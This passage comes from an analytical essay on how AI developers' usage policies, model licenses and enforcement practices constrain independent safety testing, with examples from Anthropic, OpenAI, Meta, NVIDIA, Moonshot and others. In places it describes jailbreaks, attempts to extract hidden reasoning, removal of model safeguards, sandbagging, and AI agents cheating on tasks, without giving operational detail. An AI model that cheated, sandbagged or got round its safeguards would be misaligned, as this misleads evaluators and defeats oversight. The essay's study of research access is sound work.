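Klyman's 2024 survey of 30 developers found that their policies differed widely. For each developer, Klyman looked for use restrictions in the terms of service, then in the license of the developer's main model, and then in any separate document that either one made binding. Klyman listed every distinct forbidden use, 127 in all, and recorded which developers mentioned each one in nearly identical words. Anthropic prohibited 69 of these uses, OpenAI and Cohere 46 each, and the Technology Innovation Institute six.

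These numbers measure detail better than strictness. A short policy with one sweeping ban scores low, and all 30 developers prohibited illegal content. Klyman's figures on training are more useful for the university team. Six developers, including Anthropic and Meta, explicitly banned training on their models' outputs. Another 16 banned building a competing service, which Klyman took to cover such training, and the remaining eight had no explicit ban.

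In the newer *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) compare terms collected in November 2025 from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and xAI. They listed the clauses in Anthropic's terms, which were the most comprehensive, then checked the other companies' terms against that list and added any clauses it lacked. They grouped the clauses into 15 broad categories. Anthropic had rules in all 15, OpenAI in 13, Google in ten, DeepSeek in eight and xAI in seven.

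Anthropic got a perfect score partly because the categories came from its and OpenAI's documents. A company that organizes its rules differently will appear to have fewer. The differences between the other companies are still informative. Only four categories appeared in all five sets of terms: illegal activity, violence and hate, child safety, and abuse of the platform.

The university team would have faced different rules at each company. Google's terms listed self-harm and suicide as examples of harmful content. DeepSeek's rules on harmful content were fairly general. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, didn't specifically mention such content, so the test's subject would have caused less trouble there. All five companies had rules against abusing the platform, and these often covered breaching guardrails and evading bans.

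It can be hard even to find out which rules apply. Davidson and colleagues found no single usage policy for Google's Gemini models, only terms for the Gemini API, broader terms for Google's APIs and a general policy on generative AI. It wasn't clear which applied to which product.

They also found clauses that affect research that has little to do with jailbreaking. OpenAI required its "review and approval" for national security uses, but the researchers found no direct link to a process for getting it. Anthropic restricted, and still restricts, systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Several companies prohibited passing a chatbot off as a human, which some psychology experiments do deliberately.

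Davidson and colleagues conclude that the terms would prohibit research on breaching guardrails, "red-teaming or not". This slightly overstates Anthropic's restriction, since the company can authorize such research. They worked only from documents and acknowledge that they still need to interview researchers, so they can't show how many studies the clauses stopped. They propose a standard "Research Use" addendum that would explicitly permit genuine research with ethical oversight, including on sensitive topics, and suggest modeling it on existing academic licenses for commercial software and datasets.

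Davidson and colleagues also remark that terms usually become stricter over time. Rules on eating disorders fit that pattern. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had an explicit ban when Klyman compared the policies in 2024, but both have one now, and Anthropic's extends to "requesting methods for restriction". But Klyman reports that Meta relaxed a license in July 2024 to let people use outputs from Llama 3.1 to improve other AI models.

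### Why companies write the clauses

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) reports that state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. It also reports new patterns of misuse in weapons development and surveillance. This misuse helps explain why Anthropic restricts multiple accounts and wants clear grounds for cutting people off, since a company that had to prove a crime first would usually act too late.

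Companies also use the policies to design their models. Klyman notes that OpenAI removed some content that violated its usage policies from GPT-4's training data, and that Anthropic used its policy to judge whether Claude 3 was wrongly refusing harmless prompts. A list of what a model should refuse has to be organized by subject, since the purpose of a request is often unclear. But the contract doesn't need to copy the list. Anthropic could train Claude to refuse every request for self-harm instructions and still promise researchers that making such requests in a responsible study doesn't breach the policy.

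Another motive is to limit legal exposure. More than 40 of the 127 forbidden uses Klyman identifies involve potentially illegal content, which Klyman attributes partly to developers' wish to reduce their liability. Davidson and colleagues similarly see companies as shifting responsibility onto users. The indemnity and the "reputational harms" clause are easiest to explain this way, because neither makes a chatbot safer.

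Klyman suspects that developers sometimes care more about reputation than harm when they decide what to ban. Of the 30 policies, 26 mention misinformation and only 21 mention child sexual abuse material. The inference from these counts is shaky because a developer that had already banned illegal content may have seen no need to mention child sexual abuse material separately, whereas it would have to name misinformation, which is often legal, to ban it.

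The restrictions on training with model outputs protect companies from copying. Developers spend heavily on their models, and a rival could get some of the benefit for much less by training on the outputs. Klyman points out that the bans also limit the supply of datasets made from model outputs, which favors companies that already have strong models.

This concern hardly applies to a self-harm classifier, which nobody could use in place of Claude or ChatGPT. Klyman lists self-harm among the subjects for which developers lack the data to build good filters, so the university's work might help them. OpenAI's exception for classifiers shows that a company can allow such work and still forbid copying. The exception's ban on distribution is harder to justify as a way to prevent copying, at least when researchers want to give away a program that only labels text.

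## License conditions on downloadable models

The university team could avoid most of these clauses by running an open-weight model on its own computers. It would have no account to lose, and the developer could not see its prompts or change the model during the study. Downloading also allows more thorough tests. According to Longpre and colleagues, red teamers often need the scores that a model assigns to possible next words, and a copy of the model from before its safety training to compare with the finished one. Hosted services rarely provide either. If an open-weight model failed more often in Portuguese, and the developer had released both copies, the team could check whether safety training had changed the model's behavior less in that language.

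The team would still have to follow the model's license. Klyman considers strict enforcement "near impossible" when people run a model locally, but this helps academics less than anonymous users, because academics publish their names and methods. A license may also be legally weaker than it looks, since it is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights.

### Licenses with no rules on behavior

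The MIT and Apache 2.0 licenses come from ordinary open-source software and don't restrict what people use it for. The MIT license lets people use, modify and distribute software "without restriction", wording that Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025) kept. GeekWire reported that OpenAI chose Apache 2.0 for two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Under that license, safety evaluators can ask the models for self-harm instructions, retrain them to see how easily their safeguards can be removed, and publish the altered versions. They don't need a research exemption because the license forbids none of this, although they must still follow the law and the rules of any site that hosts the altered models.

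Moonshot, a Chinese company, makes Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model of late 2026. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes it as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which came out in July. Moonshot released the newer model's weights in November (*Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, TechNode, 2026).

Kimi K3's license is almost as permissive as the MIT License. Moonshot AI requires users to obey the law and to include the license with any copies, but sets no other rules on conduct. The remaining conditions are commercial. A business that sells access to models needs a separate agreement before using K3 commercially if its corporate group earns more than $20 million in 12 months. Very large products must display the model's name. Purely internal use is exempt from both conditions.

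The 2025 license for Kimi K2 added only the display requirement to the MIT license, and K3 introduced the agreement for large hosts (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Neither change affects a safety test in a university lab. K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model, would also be one of the easiest to test lawfully if it has the same terms as K3.

### Licenses that list forbidden uses

Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) let people download and modify a model but forbid certain uses. Anyone who passes on the model, or a modified version, must impose the same restrictions on the next user. The research projects BigScience and BigCode used such licenses, with nearly identical terms. "OpenRAIL" versions allow commercial use. SIL International wrote a license for models of indigenous languages and classed it as RAIL rather than OpenRAIL because it restricts commercial use.

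RAIL restrictions mostly concern harmful purposes, such as spreading falsehoods to hurt someone. They usually don't cover tests that keep harmful output in the lab, or fine-tuning (further training) a model to probe its safeguards. Researchers can publish the fine-tuned model if they pass the restrictions on to its users. BigCode's license also requires them to document their changes, which helps others check the work. Still, the standard terms don't exempt research, and as of 2024 Klyman knew of no case in which a court had tested enforcement based on the restrictions.

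### Company licenses and the removal of safeguards

Some companies write their own licenses, which forbid people to weaken a model's safeguards. This rule is a bigger obstacle for red teamers than a list of banned harmful uses, because it can prohibit a test whatever its purpose.

Amazon's Ergo, a programming model released on December 1, 2026, has an acceptable-use policy that prohibits deliberately bypassing the model's safeguards. According to KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026), a German guide to the license, people may use the model for research, fine-tune it and even sell modified versions, but the policy always applies. Within a day of the release, versions altered to bypass the safeguards were circulating on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. KIberblick warns that using one breaches the license.

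The rule prevents one of the most useful tests of an open-weight model, which is to measure how dangerous it is without its safeguards. The public has reason to know this about Ergo because criminals can remove its safeguards. A researcher running the test would breach the license whether she removed the safeguards herself or downloaded a version with them already removed.

Amazon also prohibits using Ergo to reconstruct its training data, which could rule out tests of whether the model repeats private information or copyrighted text from that data. But KIberblick found no rule on using Ergo's outputs to train other models, so the university team could build its self-harm classifier and give it away.

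The chipmaker NVIDIA (2025) went further in its October 2025 license for models. A user's rights end automatically if she bypasses, disables or weakens a guardrail "without a substantially similar Guardrail appropriate for your use case". It isn't clear that a locked-down lab computer would count as substantially similar, though a team could argue that it is appropriate for its use case. Even a successful jailbreak test could count as a bypass and automatically end the researcher's license.

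The newer agreement from NVIDIA (2026) has no such clause and makes the license irrevocable except under a clause on lawsuits. A company can evidently release models without forbidding users to alter the safeguards. However, both agreements require users to cover third-party claims against NVIDIA arising from their use or distribution of a model, so a team that publishes a deliberately weakened version takes on that risk.

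Naming rules can also make it awkward to release a modified model. Anyone who fine-tunes a model from the Chinese company MiniMax and distributes the result must begin its name with "MiniMax". A model that researchers had deliberately made unsafe would then carry the developer's brand, which neither side is likely to want.

### Meta's Llama terms

Meta's Llama licenses incorporate an acceptable-use policy. Llama 2's policy prohibits using the model to promote or facilitate harms such as suicide and eating disorders, so the university team could argue, as it could with OpenAI, that a test does neither. Llama 4's policy also forbids intentionally circumventing or removing safety measures. Neither policy has a general exemption for research.

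Llama 2's license also ends on the day a user sues Meta, or anyone else, claiming that the model or its outputs infringe her intellectual property. A novelist who sued after finding that Llama 2 recites her book could no longer run the model under that license, even to gather more evidence. Publishing her findings without suing wouldn't trigger the clause.

Clauses like this have a precedent in open-source software, where they discourage people from using a program while suing others over it. Apache 2.0's version is much milder, because a user who sues, claiming that the software infringes a patent, loses only the patent license. NVIDIA's two agreements are closer to Llama 2's and end the whole license for the model if the user brings a copyright or patent suit. The 2025 agreement covers suits over the model and modified versions of it, and the 2026 agreement adds suits over its outputs.

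Under its Llama 4 policy, Meta grants no license for multimodal models, which process images as well as text, to individuals domiciled in the European Union or companies with their principal place of business there. Both Llama 4 models that Meta released in 2025, Scout and Maverick, are multimodal. People in the EU may still use products that others have built with them, so a researcher living in Berlin can test a chatbot based on Llama 4 but has no license to run the model herself. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers her university, since it isn't a company in the ordinary sense.

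Llama matters less than it did in 2024, when much outside research relied on Llama 2. Meta has newer models, including Muse Wonder, and researchers now have stronger open-weight models.

### Research-only licenses

Research-only licenses restrict who may use a model and for what purpose, not which prompts they may enter. For example, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 [dev] Non-Commercial License* permits "non-commercial and non-production use" of the company's image generator. Klyman reports that developers often release noncommercial models under licenses with no list of forbidden uses, such as a Creative Commons license that bars commercial use. Academics can usually red team such models freely.

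A startup that tests models for clients is in a weaker position than a university, because a developer could call its work commercial even though it may be the same work. According to IntuitionLabs' *Open-Weight AI Model Licenses* (2026), several developers release both permissive and restricted versions within one model family, so evaluators also have to check the license of the exact version they download.

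The table compares how these licenses treat three common steps in safety research. None has a general research exemption, although the permissive ones hardly need one.

| License | Eliciting harmful output | Fine-tuning away safeguards | Publishing the altered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT, Apache 2.0 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed with the license text |
| Kimi K3 | Allowed if lawful | Allowed if lawful | Allowed with the license text |
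| RAIL | Usually allowed | Usually allowed | Allowed if the restrictions go with it |
| Llama 4 | Arguable; jailbreaking probably a breach | Breach | Breach |
| Ergo | Breach if it takes a deliberate bypass | Breach | Breach |
| NVIDIA, 2025 | May end the license if it takes a bypass | Ends the license without a similar guardrail | Same |
| NVIDIA, 2026 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed with the license text |
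| Research-only | Often allowed | Often allowed | Noncommercially, if at all |

### When the model is too big to run

The best open-weight models are too large for most university computers. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes. Ergo's smallest official version is 626 gigabytes and needs at least four or eight current data-center chips, depending on the chip. A team without such hardware will probably pay a cloud company to run the model, and must then accept that company's terms as well as the model's license.

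Those terms can add restrictions that the license doesn't contain. Amazon prohibits Bedrock customers from using the service to "disable or circumvent any safety filters or mechanisms" in Bedrock or its models, according to AWS terms quoted by ConductAtlas. Databricks forbids its customers from using Kimi models or their outputs to develop competing products, a restriction that isn't in the K3 license.

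Cost gives researchers a strong reason to accept. Bedrock charges $3 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) that Ergo generates. If its answers averaged 500 tokens, the team's 10,000 answers would cost about $15. A university that hosts Ergo for outside researchers, however, might need Amazon's permission. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that providers offering Ergo as a service need a separate agreement if their group's revenue exceeds $20 million in any 12 months, and many universities take in far more than that.

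### What tests of open models miss

Longpre and colleagues found that researchers generally prefer to test products that millions of people already use. The most popular chatbots run on hosted models. Testing an open-weight model is worthwhile in itself, because people use those models too, but it is less reliable as a substitute for testing ChatGPT or Claude.

Open-weight models are generally some months behind the best hosted models in capability. If a dangerous ability first appears in a hosted model, researchers who work only with open weights may have to wait months to study it.

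The gap varies widely by task. In the results Amazon (2026) published with Ergo, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9% on the programming test DeepSWE, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 71.2%. On a test of scientific work, GPT-6 Astra scored 67.9%, Kimi 35.7% and Ergo 21.3%. A researcher therefore can't tell from a single figure in months whether an open model is a good stand-in for studying a particular ability.

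Developers may also deliberately weaken an open model, since they can't withdraw it after release. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot said it cut hacking data before releasing the model's weights. Franzen nevertheless lists software security among the model's strengths, so the effect may be modest. But a poor score on a hacking test could partly reflect Moonshot's precautions, so it would be weak evidence that hosted models are equally harmless.

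Safeguards are even harder to compare. A downloaded model normally has only the safeguards its developer trained into it, while a hosted one may also have filters on inputs and outputs, and staff who suspend suspicious accounts. If the university team found that an open model gave self-harm instructions in 5% of cases, the rate for a hosted chatbot could be lower because a filter blocked some of those responses, or higher if the hosted model's own training were worse.

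In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues found that jailbreaks developed on open-weight models also worked on several hosted ones, though far less often on Anthropic's Claude 2 than on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. That experiment is old, and the difference between the two companies' models suggests that researchers can't assume a flaw will transfer. They can develop a test on an open model and try a small sample of it on a hosted one, but they then need an account and have to accept the hosted model's terms.

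## How companies enforce their terms, and the effect on researchers

When a researcher breaks the terms of a hosted model, an automated system usually responds before a person does. It flags the request and either blocks it or passes it to a weaker model. If she continues, the company may warn her and then suspend her account, though she can sometimes appeal the suspension. Legal action is the last resort. Companies can skip steps, and they disclose far more about blocking requests than about suspending accounts.

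### From detection to legal threats

Anthropic detects violations partly with classifiers, separate AI systems that check for misuse and can stop the main model from answering. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the June announcement of its most capable public model at the time, Anthropic also introduced 30-day retention of all traffic on models of that class, including traffic through other companies' platforms. A tester who uses one of these models can no longer count on a cloud company to keep her prompts from Anthropic, as she could under Anthropic's 2024 arrangement with Google.

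Anthropic promises not to train models on these records and to log every time an employee looks at them. It wants the records partly to catch attacks spread across many requests, but a safety test with 10,000 prompts looks much like such an attack. According to their 2025 documentation, OpenAI normally kept API logs for up to 30 days to monitor for abuse, and Google kept Gemini API prompts and outputs for 55 days.

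Anthropic discloses the most about blocking. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5 in Claude's apps, a less capable Opus model answers instead, and the app notifies the user. The API normally refuses the request and, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, identifies the policy area involved. Testers can therefore at least distinguish a classifier's block from the model's own refusal.

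The blocks also stop harmless requests. Anthropic said at launch that it had tuned Fable 5's classifiers conservatively, though on average they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Safety researchers ask about dangerous subjects more than the average user, so they probably trigger the classifiers more often. In October 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI blocks video game cloning and reverse-engineering*, in Tom's Hardware, collected complaints that Claude was refusing innocuous reverse engineering, possibly because of a new instruction not to recreate existing games. The complaints come from users, but they suggest how a rule against one abuse can also block harmless work that resembles it.

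Companies have been less open about warnings and suspensions. Longpre and colleagues examined the policies of seven companies in early 2024 and found that only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement decisions. They found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

Disclosure has improved since then. By 2025 Anthropic accepted appeals and published counts of banned accounts, appeals and successful appeals. Google's documentation for the Gemini API described steps that escalated from contacting the developer to closing the account. But Anthropic's figures don't separate researchers from spammers or fraudsters, so it's impossible to tell from them how often the company suspends people for testing its models.

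Legal threats are rarer and appear mostly in the contracts. In its 2023 terms, Midjourney warned users that if they knowingly infringed copyright and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". A researcher who checks whether the product copies films has to deliberately produce images that copy them, so she could reasonably think the warning applies to her. OpenAI has also attacked outside testing in court, when it sought to dismiss the New York Times's copyright infringement suit partly by alleging that the newspaper's research into its models amounted to hacking.

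### Documented suspensions and warnings

The best-known suspensions happened at Midjourney. Reid Southen and Gary Marcus were testing whether its image generator reproduced copyrighted films. In a January 2024 article for IEEE Spectrum, they reported that Midjourney banned Southen after he publicized his first results, and again when he reported more results from a new account. Longpre and colleagues add that he received no warning or explanation. Midjourney also blocks banned users' credit cards and email addresses, and it gave no refunds, so repeated suspensions soon cost a tester hundreds of dollars.

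Southen co-wrote both accounts, so they are not independent of each other. There is little reason to doubt that Midjourney suspended him, but its motive is uncertain. It may have objected to the criticism or to the copyrighted images, and it may have imposed the second ban simply because he returned after the first.

Longpre and colleagues also knew of OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection suspending accounts during public interest research, though Midjourney suspended researchers most often. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so nobody else can check what the researchers did, how many lost their accounts or whether they got them back.

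Warnings can also interrupt research. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons through a problem in text before it answers, but showed ChatGPT users only a summary of that reasoning. Ars Technica reported that OpenAI emailed users who tried to extract the full text, told them to stop and threatened to cut off their access to the model. Some users said that just asking about the model's reasoning had triggered a warning. Marco Figueroa, who ran programs at Mozilla that pay people for finding flaws in AI models, received a warning and complained that it hindered his safety research.

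OpenAI had said publicly that it hid the model's reasoning partly for competitive advantage, since a rival could train its own model on the text. But the same text could help an outsider learn whether the model had planned to deceive a user, so hiding it also limited safety testing.

Anthropic's dispute with OpenAI in 2025 was mainly about competition. WIRED reported in August that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude because OpenAI's staff were using Anthropic's programming tools, which Anthropic called a direct violation of its terms. OpenAI had also been comparing Claude with its own models and testing how Claude handled subjects such as self-harm. OpenAI replied that evaluating competitors' models was standard in the industry. Anthropic agreed and said OpenAI would keep API access for benchmarking and safety evaluation. Later that month, the two companies published safety tests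 of each other's models.

This case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a university. OpenAI builds competing models, which makes it a more obvious target for enforcement, but it also has the standing to negotiate. Anthropic publicly accepted that even its main competitor should be able to test Claude's safety, but its usage policy doesn't give academics the same assurance.

### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

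The most important enforcement case of 2026 involved no suspensions. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, it announced that Claude Opus 4.8 would answer instead in three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. Anthropic promised to tell users each time this happened. It described a fourth restriction only in Fable 5's system card, a 319-page safety report.

Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes a passage that Anthropic has since replaced. In it, the company said it had limited Fable 5's effectiveness on requests "targeting frontier LLM development" (work on the most advanced large language models). Its examples included software for the first stage of training, systems for training across many machines, and AI chip design.

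Fable 5 would still answer these requests itself instead of passing them to another model, but Anthropic would make its answers less useful by altering the prompt, steering the model's internal activity or slightly retraining it. These safeguards would "not be visible to the user".

Anthropic used a technical restriction to enforce its terms, which already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models. It argued that the limit "avoids accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms". The limit can worsen the answers a company receives even if that company ignores the contract. Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up developers who might build equally risky models without comparable safeguards. It expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organizations, according to the original text quoted by thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos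 5*.

Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, wrote that the policy painted Anthropic as "anti-science" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Some AI safety experts who normally side with Anthropic also criticized the policy. By the next day the company had apologized and promised to make the limits visible.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because people can probe them for weaknesses. The company said hidden safeguards could be narrower and would let it release the model quickly with few false alarms, but it now called choosing them "the wrong tradeoff".

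Anthropic kept the restriction but changed how it enforced it. Under Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026), dated June 11, flagged requests go to an Opus model and the user is notified, or the API refuses them and gives a reason. The company warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers. A day later it suspended all access to the model because of a US export control directive, then later restored it. Fable models up to version 5.2 still block what Anthropic calls "a narrow set" of development tasks, including chip design and infrastructure for training across many machines.

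Biologists have faced a broader but visible restriction. At launch, most biology and chemistry requests to Fable 5 went to Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* announced more help for clinicians, but acknowledged that Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research because requests on subjects such as virology and toxicology went to Opus 5. An outsider trying to measure how much Fable 5 could help with a biological weapon would therefore mostly be testing Opus.

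### Why hidden changes spoil an evaluation

An evaluator needs to know which system produced the answers she is scoring, because a safeguard can pass a task to a different model. In Anthropic's own results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 programming tasks, Fable 5 scored 84.3%, but in 20.9% of its trials a safeguard triggered and Opus 4.8 finished the task. Opus 4.8 scored 82.7% by itself. Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, scored 88%, but Anthropic offers it only to selected partners.

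The 84.3% figure fairly measures what an ordinary customer gets but understates the underlying model's ability. Readers can tell only because Anthropic disclosed the fallbacks. If the limits had been hidden, an outside evaluator would have had no way to find out what the figure measured.

The limits affected only a small share of traffic, but they would still have affected a researcher evaluating the model's skill at AI research, because her questions would have been exactly the kind Anthropic was looking for. Suppose she set 100 such tasks, and the model could solve 80 normally but only 50 with the limits active. She would report 50% and might conclude that the model could do little to speed up AI development, while Anthropic would have an unrestricted version that solves 80. Repeating the test would only give her a more precise estimate of the restricted model's score.

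She could also mistake Anthropic's interference for a flaw in the model. According to the system card, early prototypes of the hidden limits caused "repeated reasoning failures". If the released version had done the same, an outsider might have published those failures as a weakness of Fable 5. The problem would be worst for researchers who study sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that to an outsider, a silently limited Fable 5 looks just like a model that is sandbagging of its own accord.

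The essay also argues that users can't report a false alarm they never see, so the company loses the complaints that would help it correct its classifiers. It adds that the company could widen the restriction without outsiders noticing, because they couldn't tell a wider restriction from a general decline in quality. One reader reported that, after the change, Fable 5 handed over to Opus while he was checking the mathematics in a machine learning paper. He said the work was good enough that he wouldn't have known without the notice.

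The best argument for secrecy is that a visible block also helps attackers by showing them which attempts have failed. The essay concedes this but asks why, in that case, Anthropic didn't hide its safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons, where misuse seems more dangerous. Anthropic's explanation suggests that the choice had more to do with releasing the model quickly.

### Evidence that researchers hold back

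Longpre and colleagues give the fullest account of how enforcement affects AI researchers. From informal discussions among themselves and with other colleagues, they report that many researchers wait for someone else to go first and then copy that person's methods. Some choose milder subjects to avoid trouble, for instance by testing text when images would reveal more. Others tell only close contacts about flaws they find because they are unsure what they may publish.

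The authors describe their sample as "imperfect". It includes only people who chose to do safety research and leaves out those who were deterred or never had access, which would make the authors underestimate deterrence. But they were also arguing for legal protection, and people who believe they need it may remember frightening episodes best. The authors give no counts, so readers can't tell which bias is larger.

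The Fable 5 episode added a small piece of evidence. The LessWrong essay describes conversations with many friends in safety research on the day after the launch. Almost none could tell whether their work would trigger the hidden limits, and they were very hesitant to use the model. This was an informal poll at the height of a controversy. But their uncertainty was reasonable, because safety researchers often train models themselves and Anthropic hadn't said exactly where ordinary research ended and frontier development began.

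The data is better in computer security. In a 2016 survey by a working group of the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), 60% of security researchers cited the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a vendor to disclose a flaw. The question was about reporting flaws, not looking for them. A researcher who fears legal action might still run the test and then keep quiet, or publish without telling the vendor. Either outcome could be worse for users than working with the vendor to disclose the flaw.

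A year later, in *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research*, Alexander Gamero-Garrido and colleagues tried to replace anecdotes about legal threats with systematic evidence. They asked software companies for permission to test their products, and also surveyed researchers about threats they had received and how legal risk affected their choices. Asking companies directly tested their openness without relying on researchers' memories.

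Social media provides the clearest case of a company using its terms against a research project. New York University's Ad Observatory asked volunteers to install a browser extension that collected the political advertisements Facebook showed them. Facebook demanded in October 2020 that the researchers stop, and in August 2021 it disabled their accounts. It argued that the extension violated its terms and people's privacy, and cited its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. An official at the commission replied that the settlement didn't prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research. Disabling the accounts also cut the researchers off from tools they used for other studies, including work on vaccine misinformation.

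A 2023 survey by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, reported by Reuters, counted 30 canceled studies of X, formerly Twitter, 47 stalled ones and 27 in which researchers had switched to another platform. Many respondents feared that X would sue them, as it had just sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that had criticized it. But X had also ended free access to its data that year and begun charging prices that few universities could afford. Researchers who couldn't pay would have dropped their studies even without fear of a lawsuit, so the survey can't show how many projects the legal threat stopped.

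These precedents apply only partly to AI. Social media researchers mostly collect other people's posts, which raises privacy questions that testing a chatbot usually doesn't. But researchers studying Facebook could keep collecting some data through volunteers, while testers of a hosted AI model have no such alternative once the developer closes their account.

### Evidence that testing continues

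Many jailbreaks have been published, which suggests that the terms don't deter most researchers. Longpre and colleagues themselves cite 20 studies from 2023 and early 2024 in which outsiders found weaknesses in released models. Several people who wrote those studies also helped write the proposal for legal protection, so they evidently worried about the terms but did the research anyway.

Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI often didn't enforce its usage policy strictly, and they found that outside research was concentrated on OpenAI's models and on Meta's downloadable Llama models. Researchers seem to prefer models they can test with the least risk of being penalized, though OpenAI's models were also popular because they were capable and widely used. If so, the terms may have more effect on which companies outsiders examine than on how much testing they do. A company that enforces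 its terms strictly could then appear safer only because fewer people have published its flaws.

Public comparisons of AI models also continue. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on tasks. The rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, so Gray Swan was willing to publish results that embarrass a large company. But Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 includes results on a Gray Swan benchmark, and a firm whose tests developers use is less likely to lose its account than an unknown student. A test for cheating also may not require forbidden prompts, because an agent can cheat on an ordinary task.

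Another reason the published literature is weak evidence against the claim that companies' terms deter researchers is that it omits canceled studies. The same twenty papers could exist whether nobody held back or another 20 teams gave up.

The evidence suggests that the terms, and the way companies enforce them, make some researchers more cautious about which models they test, which subjects they choose and what they publish. They haven't stopped outside testing, and the evidence doesn't show that they have greatly reduced it.

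### What no study has measured

No study has measured how often researchers abandon planned tests of AI models because of the terms. A survey could estimate this, but it would have to sample from all AI researchers, including those who have never published on safety, and ask separately about cost, technical difficulty and fear of losing an account as reasons for abandoning a test.

No one outside the companies knows how often good-faith testers lose their accounts. The companies could make a rough estimate by recording which appeals came from researchers and how many succeeded. The estimate would miss people who never appealed, but it would be better evidence than a handful of anonymous cases.

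It is also unknown whether more permissive terms lead to more testing. OpenAI extended its legal protections to some research on model safety after reading an early draft of Longpre and colleagues' proposal. Researchers could compare the number of published tests of OpenAI's models before and after that change with the numbers for companies that made no such change, though the field's rapid growth would complicate the comparison.

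No one has established whether Fable 5's hidden limits distorted any published evaluations. The limits were in place only briefly, so they probably distorted few, if any. Anthropic could once have checked which evaluators' requests it had altered, but it has probably deleted almost all of the records under its retention rule.

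## Whether the terms hold up in court

Besides closing the university team's account, a developer could sue the researchers for breach of contract, copyright infringement or unauthorized access to its computers. These claims have different requirements, and a safety test does not clearly meet the requirements for any of them.

Developers have hardly ever sued over their terms, so there are few precedents. When Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, published *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), they knew of no developer that had asked a court for money or an injunction to enforce its terms. They argue that many of the terms would be hard to enforce in US courts, especially those that limit competition. Neither author is neutral, since Henderson co-wrote Longpre and colleagues' proposal to protect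 testers and Lemley has criticized contracts of this kind since the 1990s. Their argument is also partly a forecast, because they apply rulings about databases, song lyrics and social media to AI models.

### Copyright in outputs and weights

Copyright would give a company its strongest claim, because it binds even people who never accepted the terms. But the company has to own the copyright in something the researchers copied.

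Anthropic probably has no rights in Claude's answers that it could withhold from a team that broke its consumer terms. US copyright law requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a case about a picture that a computer scientist credited entirely to his machine. The US Copyright Office compares a prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist, since the user describes the work and the machine decides how to carry it out. If the person who wrote the prompt usually isn't the author, the company that built the model has an even weaker case.

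Henderson and Lemley give two reasons why copyright may not cover a model's weights either. An automated training process sets billions of numbers, and no person chooses them one by one. The numbers are also functional, like the procedures and methods of operation that US copyright law excludes.

Courts give copyright protection to object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though people can't easily read it. This suggests that copyright could protect model weights too. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a translation of a program that a person wrote, whereas weights have no such original. The distinction is reasonable, but developers make many decisions about training data and methods, and a court could find enough human creativity in those decisions to protect the weights.

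A company could instead argue that its weights are a compilation of the training data, or that they contain works whose copyright it owns. Developers have good reason to avoid either argument, because most of the data belongs to other people, many of whom are suing AI companies, claiming that models store copies of their work.

Someone who tests a hosted model has a simpler defense, because she never copies the weights. Copyright in weights therefore matters mainly for downloaded models, whose licenses permit copying on certain conditions. If copyright doesn't cover the weights, nobody needs that permission, and the licensor loses the usual means of enforcing the license.

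Even if copyright protects the weights, US courts distinguish between a condition, which limits permission to copy, and an ordinary promise, which the company can enforce only as a contract. A rule against eliciting harmful text looks like an ordinary promise, because breaking it has little to do with copying. The term in NVIDIA's 2025 license that ends the license when a user bypasses a guardrail looks more like a condition.

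In 2023, Meta tried to use copyright law against people who shared its first Llama model without permission, sending takedown notices to sites that hosted unofficial copies. According to Henderson and Lemley, it eventually gave up as the copies spread and recipients began to contest the notices.

### Who has accepted the contract

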